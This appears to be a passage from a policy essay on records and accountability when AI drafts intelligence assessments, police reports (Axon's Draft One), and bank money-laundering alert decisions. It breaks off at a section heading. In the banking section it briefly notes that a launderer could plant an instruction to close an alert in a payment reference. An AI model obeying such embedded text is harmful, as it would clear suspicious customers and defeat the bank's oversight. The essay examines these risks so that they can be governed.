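Intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings when appropriate. The directive does not specify which member of staff is responsible for a given report, or require anyone to sign for the AI's part in it. Agencies instead need a process for identifying who is accountable when a system produces something inaccurate or unexpected. Agencies then face Bovens's problem of many hands, because the supplier, technical team, analyst and editor may each blame another. By contrast, an FBI case agent who swears to an application is named on it before any problem arises.

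An analyst also needs information and time to reject a finding. The summary alone provides no grounds for rejecting it, and an analyst with twenty minutes before a deadline may not have time to look for any.

Agencies must tell readers, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. They can omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. The directive does not define substantial influence. Software that only selects the articles an analyst reads may influence the assessment more than software that polishes the analyst's prose, even though polishing looks more like AI writing.

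### Exemptions and waivers

Most of ICD 505 does not apply to AI that is free to the public, provided the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public and without modification. The rules on audits and the registry therefore do not cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot about the port's history. The citation rules still apply if the answer ends up in a covered report, because they apply to sources regardless of the software used. Two other exemptions cover tests of products that an agency may buy, and AI from a parent department that is not for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks.

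ODNI must set up a framework for managing AI risk across the agencies, including AI that the other rules exempt, such as the free chatbot. Agencies can waive the framework's minimum practices, but they must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, normally within three days, and keep an inventory. The civil liberties officer can see the waivers, but the public generally can't, so it can't tell whether they are rare or routine.

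### What Trump rescinded in June 2026

ODNI's directive takes its minimum practices from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024, and from a companion framework that restricted certain uses of AI. For example, the framework barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and directs the agencies to adopt advanced commercial models faster. It bans using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible and accountable for meeting these obligations at every level of command.

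The memorandum places responsibility with the agency head, higher up than ICD 505 does. An agency head is easy to identify and can change how the whole agency works, but will know little about why one analyst accepted one summary. The two rules are compatible, and a reviewer would need both the head to answer for the tools and training and the analyst to answer for the judgement. Neither rule gives outsiders much power to hold anyone accountable, since the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

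NSPM-11 called for a new policy on governing AI in the government's classified systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, were to issue it. The policy was to include reporting requirements and, where appropriate, follow the rules for civilian agencies. It is unclear whether it has come out. Agencies do not have to update their own rules to match the policy until it exists, so a delay would prolong the uncertainty about the old rules.

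ICD 505 has probably survived, at least in part. The memorandum does not rescind it by name, and the directive rests on statutes as well as presidential policy. ODNI still listed it among the directives in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the intelligence community's *AI Ethics* page also still listed the NSM-25 framework that month. An archived copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

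If ICD 505 stands, the duties to audit AI, track provenance and register models still make sense, because they do not depend on NSM-25. But the risk provisions still require an agency to apply minimum practices whose source the president has withdrawn, and to report any waiver of requirements that may no longer exist. The free chatbot is affected most, since the risk framework was the only part of the directive that covered it.

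NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that soldiers rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House introduced this rule to prevent suppliers from switching off or altering such systems, but it should also help traceability, because a reviewer can at least find out that a model changed between two reports. To reconstruct an old report, the agency would also have to keep the earlier model or negotiate continued access to it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

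### Does documentation slow the agencies down?

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The memorandum Trump signed criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. In March, before the signing, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed adoption.

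The complaint is a serious one, because ICD 203 also requires timeliness, and an assessment of the port is useless if it arrives after the port has closed. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, urged managers to break the analytic process into parts and automate some of them, so that policymakers get answers sooner. If every use of a tool requires a form, analysts will avoid the tool or, worse, use it and leave it out of the endnotes.

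NSPM-11 gives no figure for how much time documentation has taken, and some of the rules may save time. Eliot Jardines, a former head of open-source work at ODNI, told Federal News Network that ICS 206-01 had made citation "much easier to do" in many ways because it gave clear examples. Software can also fill in the model version, prompt, settings, date and saved output, which make up most of the endnote. An agency can test a tool once and reuse the results in hundreds of reports, until the model changes. The analyst still has to spend time comparing the summary with the articles. Cutting this step would save time, but it is the one most likely to catch an error.

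Critics think the memorandum goes too far in the other direction. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism has some force as long as the details are missing. A duty to obey the law at every level of command tells an analyst very little about what to save when an AI tool drafts a paragraph. The new governance policy could supply those details, if it resembles the rules it replaced more than the memorandum's tone suggests. (Intelligence services in Europe do not get them from the EU's AI Act, which excludes national security.)

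### Can AI meet the analytic standards?

Some doubts about AI would remain even if documentation took no effort. Under ICD 203, authors are expected to know the basis for their judgements. When a human analyst writes "likely", an editor can ask what would change the analyst's mind and get an answer that draws on the analyst's earlier thinking. A language model will answer the same question fluently, but its answer is new text that may be unrelated to how it arrived at the word "likely".

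The standard on changes in judgement raises a similar difficulty. Analysts have to explain how new information or different reasoning led them to depart from an earlier assessment. Suppose the agency installs a new model, and the draft judgement based on the same forty articles changes from "unlikely" to "likely". There is no new information, and nobody can identify what changed in the reasoning. The honest explanation is that the agency changed its software, which would not reassure a policymaker. If the analyst writes a more reassuring explanation, the report will contain reasons the analyst came up with after the judgement had changed.

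Models may also blur information and judgement. A summary that changes "the opposition claims that the navy is preparing a blockade" to "the navy is preparing a blockade" still reads well but removes the distinction that the third standard requires.

The best reply is that reviewers apply ICD 203 to the finished report, not to the author's thinking. Human analysts also misremember why they reached a conclusion, and afterwards write up their reasons in a tidier order. Reviewers could score AI and human drafts against the same criteria without knowing which is which. Likelihood judgements are even easier to test, because between 55 and 80 per cent of the events an author calls "likely" should happen. A human analyst may need years to make enough forecasts for a fair test, while a model can make thousands in a day on questions that will be settled within weeks.

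Such a test would be good evidence about the tool, but it would not show whether this judgement about this port is sound, because the port may be unlike anything in the test. To assess the judgement, the reader still needs sources to check and assumptions to challenge, and an analyst who has already checked and challenged them. AI can help with this work, and models may well be better than tired people at listing alternative explanations for two patrol boats. The analyst then has to decide which explanations belong in the report.

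None of these directives forbids an AI agent from searching, weighing the sources and drafting the whole assessment. Humans have a role because ICD 206 defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has reviewed or validated before sending it to outside readers. The definition does not specify how thorough the review must be, and it assumes that a report goes through an agency before reaching the reader. If a policymaker could ask an agency's AI system directly about the port, the answer might arrive with a watermark but no analyst responsible for it. It is doubtful whether that answer would count as an analytic product, and therefore whether anyone would be required to give the policymaker an endnote.

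## Police reports drafted by AI

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how it shapes decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) notes that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so defence lawyers seldom question the officer about the report in front of a jury.

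Hundreds of American police departments now use Draft One, which turns body-camera recordings into draft reports. Its maker, Axon, is also the largest supplier of body cameras in the United States. When officers in Warren, Michigan, tried Draft One, they had to write as little as 10 per cent of a report's narrative themselves.

### How Draft One worked in 2025

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One software in July 2025, based on police records and the company's manuals. The software transcribed the audio from the officer's camera, and a variant of ChatGPT wrote a narrative from the transcript. The model did not use the video, so any detail that nobody had said aloud could only be a guess. Where information was missing, the model could leave a placeholder in brackets, which the officer could fill in or delete.

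The officer was supposed to correct the draft and then sign a statement that they had reviewed it and that it matched their recollection. They could then copy the text into the department's records system. When they closed the window, the draft disappeared. Departments that used Axon's own records system kept the submitted report there, but not the draft.

Some errors are easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, a microphone picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Other errors look plausible. In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a test in which officers ran Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said that there were no threats.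 An officer caught the mistake, which could not have been detected from the draft alone.

### What the logs left out

Draft One kept logs of when someone requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. The logs did not contain the draft or the officer's edits, so a police chief could find out that an officer had used the software but not which sentences it had written. The chief also could not assume that the officer had read the draft. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

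Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, which did more for auditability than Axon's logs. Its staff could search for the words "draft one", and they found more than 3,000 reports from a period of about four months.

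When a journalist asked Frederick for its AI-drafted reports in 2024, an Axon representative explained that there was no filter for them, then exported the data from Axon's internal tracking. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the officers' changes, to help Axon improve the product. Departments can opt out. Axon removes personal details from the summaries, so they would be of little use in a particular case. The programme does show that software could compare the two texts.

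Axon had chosen not to store the drafts. One of its product managers explained at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the defence, which might include a draft that contradicts the signed report.

Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is one author with one train of thought, whereas Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer, and arguably produces two records. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer's rough draft is at least written by someone who was at the incident.

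Officers reused wording long before AI. Police narratives often repeat boilerplate with only the names, dates and a few details changed, according to the legal journal Jotwell's review of Ferguson's article. Like AI drafting, this can hide what an officer actually saw. But readers can recognise boilerplate by comparing reports, while a sentence that a model writes about a specific incident looks like the officer's observation.

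### California, Utah and King County

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a report that AI has written in whole or part must name each AI program used and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on every page or in the body of the text. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct". The police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and what footage, if any, the report was based on.

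The law therefore lets software write the whole narrative, provided a named officer vouches for the facts. Vouching for the facts is a stronger promise than Axon's default acknowledgement, in which the officer says they believe the report accurately represents their recollection.

Summaries of the law differ on which drafts an agency must keep. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* tells agencies to keep all of them and to log who made edits. An early version of the bill did require all drafts, but the enacted text requires only the first, which it defines as the narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It does not require a log of edits. A reviewer can compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed, but not who made each change if both the officer and a sergeant worked on the text. The definition also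 leaves some doubt about what to keep when an officer discards one draft and generates another.

The section sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it. It also does not entitle a defendant to see the draft, so a defence lawyer would have to obtain it under the ordinary disclosure rules.

Utah had already passed a law, SB 180, earlier in 2025. According to EFF, it requires AI-written reports to carry a disclaimer and officers to certify that they checked the reports for accuracy. A Utah prosecutor therefore learns that AI wrote some of a report, but may not be able to find out which part.

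Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. In their memo, they say this is their decision for now and that they hope the products will become reliable. The refusal is simple and requires no drafts or audit trail, but it depends on the police admitting that they used AI.

### What Axon changed

When Newsom signed the law, EFF pointed out that Draft One did not then keep what California required. Unless Axon changed it, police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets departments keep the original draft. Axon had it ready within about three months of the signing, so the main obstacle had been the company's own policy.

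Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, explains that the feature for saving drafts is off by default so that departments can update their retention policies first. A California department that never switches it on will break the law unless its officers save the drafts some other way. Departments can also set the software to delete each draft along with the recording it was based on, but the guide warns that this will delete drafts too early if a department keeps reports longer than recordings. The guide says the feature is available only to American police, so a force elsewhere would have to save drafts by hand.

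Departments can now run a report of all their Draft One use, which should solve Lafayette's problem. The log also records the type of incident an officer entered. By default, Draft One does not draft reports about felonies or arrests, though departments can lift these limits. A reviewer can use the log to see whether an officer who was denied a draft then changed the incident type to get one.

Axon offers two settings that make it harder for officers to submit a draft unread. A department can require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, though moving or deleting words counts as changing them. It can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. An officer could still remove those sentences and leave in a false claim, such as a threat that nobody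 made.

The software still does not save the edited versions or the extra details that officers can type or dictate for the model to work into the narrative. The guide tells officers to think of these details as an informal memo "for your eyes only". The log shows that the officer provided details, but not what they were. The draft that California's law treats as purely the work of AI may therefore contain a reworded version of the officer's own account.

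### Who wrote "he made a threatening gesture"?

EFF illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture," which either the officer or the AI could have added. Suppose an officer in California pushes a man to the ground beside a parked car, and prosecutors charge the man with resisting. According to the signed report, the man "made a threatening gesture" before the push, which he denies. The car hides his hands from the camera, but on the recording the officer shouts, "Put your hand down!"

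Without the draft, the defence lawyer has the report, the recording and a log showing that the officer requested a draft at 23:10 and signed the acknowledgement at 23:24. The log doesn't show whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence about the gesture. The officer may testify that he saw the gesture and typed the sentence himself or, if the sentence becomes awkward for him, that the software wrote it and he overlooked it.

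Now suppose the department saved the draft, and it has only a placeholder where the report describes what the man did with his hand. If nobody else edited the report, the officer must have added the gesture. He can't blame the software, and the lawyer can press him on which hand it was and what made the movement threatening. The draft also helps an honest officer rebut the accusation that the software invented his evidence.

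If the sentence is already in the draft and the log shows that the officer supplied no details beforehand, the model probably inferred the gesture from the shout. The officer may sincerely remember a gesture, but that memory may have come from the draft. The court would want him to describe in his own words what he saw, and would have reason to be cautious if he could add nothing to the report.

But if the log shows that he did dictate details first, the saved draft is not enough to tell whether he described the gesture or the model made it up. The dictation would show which, but the system has discarded it.

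California's law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a difference between the draft and the report as proof that the officer changed his story. The rules for machine-generated evidence would determine whether a jury could see the draft.

### Do officers and supervisors catch the errors?

Axon's main selling point for Draft One was speed. At launch it claimed that the software would save 82 per cent of report-writing time, according to Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). Adams and his team tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, in a trial that randomly assigned 85 officers to work with or without the software. *No Man's Hand* (2024) reports that time stamps from 755 reports showed no saving. Officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant material,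 correcting mistakes and adding facts that the draft had missed, according to a Forbes investigation recounted by Techdirt.

In a survey after the trial, 48 per cent of the officers who had used Draft One still reported saving time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, measured an average of eight minutes per report with the software, against 23 without it, KQED reported in 2024. If officers there chose when to use it, they may have used it for simpler incidents. Anchorage's police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and their deputy chief told reporters that reviewing the drafts had taken up some of the time saved.

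Language models have improved much since 2024, so a new trial might well find that AI drafting saves time. But a department that measures a time saving should also check whether its officers still compare the drafts with the footage, because skipping that step is the easiest way to save time.

Supervisors can also catch errors when they review reports for approval. Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile, but found no reliable difference in overall quality. The evidence for lower accuracy is modest because only 20 of the reports came from Draft One and the ratings measured perceived accuracy. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) was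 also one of several comparisons, which increases the likelihood that at least one would appear significant by chance.

The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) read the accuracy ratings as a reassuring sign that experienced police managers are not fooled by polished prose. But the supervisors approved only about 22 per cent of each kind of report, so any doubts they had about the AI-assisted reports did not lead them to send back more of them. California's written notice is useful partly because supervisors and prosecutors can't reliably tell from the prose whether AI was involved.

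Adams also expects officers to remember less about an incident when they review a report instead of writing it, which could matter when they testify a year later. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who appeared with him in RTI International's discussion, fears a homicide trial in which the officer testifies that the AI wrote the report and he only signed it. Adams suggests that officers start with their own outline or notes, let the software turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. The notes would also show what an officer remembered before reading the AI's version. Draft One doesn't keep them, so the department would have to store them elsewhere.

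## Money-laundering alerts and suspicious activity reports

When a bank's software flags a customer for possible money laundering and the bank decides that nothing is wrong, neither the customer nor the police normally learn about the review. US law does not require the bank to record why it closed the alert. Outsiders would therefore see almost nothing of an AI agent's work in closing these alerts, whereas a defence lawyer who doubts an AI-drafted police report can read it.

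### From alert to report

Suppose a bakery in Ohio deposits $9,300, $9,600 and $9,450 in cash on three consecutive Mondays. American banks must send the government a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Splitting up cash to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is illegal.

The bank's monitoring system raises an alert because it has a rule that flags three cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within 15 days. An analyst looks at the customer's profile and past deposits, then closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. The investigator looks further, for example at the owner's other accounts and the people she pays. A compliance manager decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Banks divide this work differently,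 and in a small bank one person may do all of it.

The law mainly governs the last step, filing the report. FinCEN (2025) and the federal bank supervisors explain the rules on structuring in a joint FAQ. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. Amounts just under $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file from the day it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

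After filing, the bank must keep a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years, and give them to FinCEN, law enforcement or its supervisors on request. The analyst's note on the alert and the reasons for passing it on are largely a matter of custom. Whether the bank must keep the investigator's notes can therefore depend on whether it files a report, because the notes may then count as supporting documents. If it doesn't file, other rules still require it to keep certain transaction records, but not a record of how its staff interpreted them.

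### Why the customer cannot see the reasons

US law forbids the bank to tell the bakery's owner that it has filed a report about her. A customer who knew could move the money, destroy records or threaten the employee who raised the suspicion. Supervisors can read the report and its supporting documents because they need them to judge whether the bank is doing its job.

Some of this secrecy must also cover cases where the bank files no report. If the bank assured every cleared customer that it had filed nothing, the customers who received no assurance could guess that it had reported them. Article 73 of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027, forbids a bank to disclose even that it is assessing, or has assessed, a customer's transactions. The ban does not apply to disclosures to supervisors or for criminal investigations.

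Because of the secrecy, the owner cannot correct a mistake, although she knows most about the deposits. She could perhaps explain in a minute that she banks her weekend takings every Monday. An investigator may ask her ordinary questions about the business, but she won't know what is at stake. As with Mr R's closed account, the customer has to trust a forum that can see the file, and that forum can examine only what the bank has kept.

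### The October 2025 answer on unfiled cases

The FAQ of 9 October 2025 states that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. There is "no requirement or expectation" that it do so under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, or its implementing regulations. FinCEN encouraged such notes in 2006 but never required them. If a bank chooses to write one, a short statement will usually suffice, though it may want to explain more in a complex investigation.

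In October 2000, to spare banks from filing repeatedly on the same customer, FinCEN suggested a "general rule of thumb" that they report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat this suggestion as a duty to review the customer separately after each report. Twenty-five years later, in another answer in the FAQ, FinCEN told banks that they have no such duty and may rely on their ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed.

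In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said that reports should help law enforcement by providing the most useful information, "not by overwhelming the system with noise", and that compliance takes real resources. This argument is reasonable because monitoring rules flag many ordinary businesses. An investigator who spends twenty minutes explaining why a bakery's transactions are not suspicious has less time to examine a customer who may be laundering drug money.

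A bank still has good reasons to keep notes. The FAQ leaves in place the expectation that a bank's controls be "reasonably designed" to identify and report suspicious activity, which is hard to demonstrate without a record of its decisions. If the bakery triggers another alert in March, the notes will also show the next analyst what the last one checked.

In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau discuss litigation over payments that banks release to people who may be defrauding older customers. They expect documented alerts and review decisions to shape the claims, the disputes over disclosure, and the banks' defences about what they knew. A bank's notes may show that it made sensible enquiries, or that it ignored a clear warning. A bank's lawyer might therefore recommend keeping fewer notes, because they could support a customer's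 claim.

The argument from cost is weaker for an AI agent, whose software can save each search and result as it goes.

### An agent that closes alerts

Errors in suspicious activity reports are easier to catch than alerts closed by mistake. A detective who finds a wrong name in a report, or an account that makes no sense, can ask the bank about it. Nobody outside the bank reads a closed alert, and a money launderer whom the bank has wrongly cleared will not complain. The mistake may never be discovered, or may come to light only years later, if police reach the customer by another route.

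This makes the agent's performance hard to measure. If the bank compared the agent's decisions with those its analysts made on the same alerts, a high rate of agreement would show only that the agent decides as the analysts did, including in the cases they got wrong. A fall in the number of reports is also ambiguous, since the agent may be filtering out harmless cases or missing serious ones. The FBI had a similar difficulty with its compliance rate, which did not count the searches that staff should have run and didn't.

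An agent's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it treats "cash-intensive business" in a customer's profile as enough to explain cash, it may close every cash alert on such customers across the bank. An analyst with the same habit would do less damage, because colleagues who think differently handle other alerts.

Customers also write some of the text that an agent reads. A launderer can put "flour, invoice 118" in a payment reference to suggest an innocent purpose, which might fool a person too. The reference could even contain an instruction to close the alert, which a language model might follow. To investigate, a reviewer would need the exact text that the agent read as well as its conclusion.

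The bank has little incentive to prevent its agent from wrongly closing alerts. Every alert that the agent passes on takes up an investigator's time, while a wrongly closed alert has no consequences for the bank unless somebody discovers it. A bank that adjusts its agent to pass on fewer cases saves investigators' time immediately.

The bank could have staff rework a random sample of closed alerts to estimate how many suspicious cases it has missed. It could also limit the agent to closing narrow types of alert, or to recommending closure and leaving the decision to an analyst. The last option puts a person's name on every decision, but analysts would face the same problem of volume as the FBI's lawyers.

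### What American supervisors say about AI

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the main US guidance on banks' statistical models, which dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the models in anti-money-laundering systems.

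The new guidance covers how banks should test, validate, monitor and govern their models. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In the bakery's case, it would apply to a statistical model that scored the alert, but not to the simple rule that raised it or a language-model agent that closed it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

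Despite the exclusion, generative and agentic tools remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies also said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes the OCC's report that spring on risks to banks, in which the OCC said that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI into "material financial decisions", but listed a lack of explainability among the problems and noted that the industry's validation methods were still evolving.

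On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that measure, an agent that can close alerts deserves more scrutiny than one that summarises them for an analyst, even if both use the same model.

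Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may document before deploying an agent: its purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. It also suggests that monitoring cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for money-laundering alerts because an agent could assess thousands of shops and restaurants correctly and still miss one that launders money for a trafficking ring.

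According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and says that "a human", whom it does not name, reviewed, edited and approved the content.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026), an article in Quartz, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, including its governance, suppliers and kill switches. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that the agencies' umbrella group published in September.

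Brokerage firms must also file suspicious activity reports. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA reminds firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use generative AI. The risks of agents include acting beyond what the user intended and accidentally using or disclosing sensitive information, according to Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends and Current Practices*. FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents. Accidentally disclosing an alert could be a serious breach. For example, an agent that investigates the bakery and also answers customers' emails might tell the owner why the bank has delayed her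 payment.

Neither OCC document requires a bank to have a person approve a closed alert or to keep a record of what the agent did. But an examiner can ask how the bank knows that its agent works, and the bank will find that hard to answer if it has only one-line notes.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

By contrast, Article 77 of the EU regulation requires a bank to keep a record of each assessment of suspicious transactions, including the information it considered and the result, "whether or not" it files a report. The bank must keep this record for five years after the customer leaves. If a bank in Lyon assesses a bakery's deposits in 2028 and the bakery closes its account in 2040, it must keep the record until 2045. By then the bank will probably have replaced its AI system several times, so it would need to store the agent's records in a form that people can read without the original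 software.

The regulation does not specify how long a first look must last to count as an assessment. A bank might argue that an agent which dismisses an alert in two seconds has sorted it without assessing it. That argument would be weak if the agent compared the deposits with the customer's profile and concluded that they were innocent, because an assessment consists of that kind of judgement.

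Article 76 allows banks to make decisions with automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The systems may process only data the bank obtained through customer due diligence (its checks on who its customers are and how they use their accounts). Decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or change the level of checks on them, need "meaningful human intervention". The customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

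Article 76 does not require human intervention to close an alert. As the article is worded, an agent could close the bakery's alert alone, but not the bakery's account. The compliance officer, not the agent, must send any report to the national financial intelligence unit. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

The limit on data may be the tighter constraint. Article 69 requires the bank to assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows. For example, another bank might share a warning about the bakery's supplier under an information-sharing partnership. The warning is relevant, but if the bank did not obtain it through its own due diligence, the agent could not process it. A person would then have to finish the assessment, and the record should show that they did.

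If a bank drops a customer partly because of a suspicion it has reported, it must explain the decision to her without disclosing the report. A language model that drafts the letter from the full file could easily reveal too much, so it would be safer to give the model only the facts that the customer may see.

### A record for one closed alert

Suppose the Ohio bank lets an agent close simple cash alerts. With invented details, the agent could leave this record for the bakery:

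| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Cash rule 14 raised alert 118204 on 17 November 2026 at 06:00: three cash deposits of $9,000–10,000 within 15 days, $28,350 in total |
| Who acted | Alert agent 3.2, under its own system account, with instructions version 41; the file also identifies the exact language model |
| Authority | The agent may close cash alerts below $50,000. Dana Ruiz, head of cash monitoring, set this limit and answers for it |
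| Searches | Deposits to the business account since 24 November 2025; customer profile; earlier alerts on the account |
| Saved material | Copies of all results as the agent received them, with times |
| Grounds for suspicion | Three deposits in a row just below $10,000 |
| Grounds against | The bakery deposited cash on all 52 Mondays, in amounts from $6,100 to $11,800. Four deposits exceeded $10,000, and the bank filed a currency report for each |
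| Missing information | No sales figures from the bakery |
| Decision | Closed at 06:03. The amounts fit normal takings, and the owner has not avoided deposits above $10,000 |
| Human review | None |

A reviewer can check much of this without rerunning the model. The agent had permission to close the alert, and it retrieved the deposits before it gave its reasons. The reviewer can also check whether the four currency reports exist. If they do, they count in the owner's favour, because someone determined to avoid such reports is unlikely to have triggered four of them.

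The saved deposit records may also weaken the agent's reasoning. Suppose all four large deposits came before April and none since has exceeded $10,000. The agent's statement about the year would be accurate, but a reviewer who saw only the summary would miss the change, which might be seasonal or might be the start of structuring.

More seriously, the list of searches shows that the agent looked up the business account but not the owner's other accounts. The reviewer checks those accounts and finds that the owner also paid $2,800 in cash into her personal account on each of the three Mondays, bringing her deposits on those days to $12,100, $12,400 and $12,250. The bank should have filed a currency report for each day, and the pattern now looks much more like structuring. She may still have an innocent explanation, but the bank had no good basis for closing the alert.

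The record includes the version of the instructions, so the bank can find every other alert the agent closed in the same way and search those customers' accounts too. Ruiz never saw the bakery's case, so she cannot say that she considered it, but she can explain why she let the agent close alerts of this size and say if anyone tested whether it looked for linked accounts.

Suppose the agent had left only the sentence "Deposits consistent with the business; no report filed." That would normally be enough under the October 2025 FAQ. But the reviewer would have to repeat the whole investigation to check the conclusion, and would still not know what the agent had missed or which other alerts to reopen. Even the full record would not show whether the agent reached its conclusion for the reasons it stated.

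The full record could also hurt the bank. The 30-day filing limit starts when the bank first detects facts that may justify a report. If the agent never retrieved the personal deposits, the bank can argue that it detected them only when the reviewer did. If the agent retrieved them on 17 November and dismissed them, a supervisor could argue that the 30 days began then, even though no employee had seen them. The FAQ does not address whether an agent's reading counts as the bank's detection. Until this is settled, a cautious bank should assume that it does.

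## Court filings and document disclosure prepared with AI

A court filing goes to an opponent who has every reason to look for mistakes in it, so courts can let lawyers write filings with almost any software, as long as a lawyer signs the result and answers for it. When a lawsuit requires a company to search a million emails and hand over the relevant ones, the opponent cannot check each choice. Since 2012, courts have accepted software that makes these choices without giving reasons, usually because random samples show that it misses few relevant documents.

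### What a signature certifies

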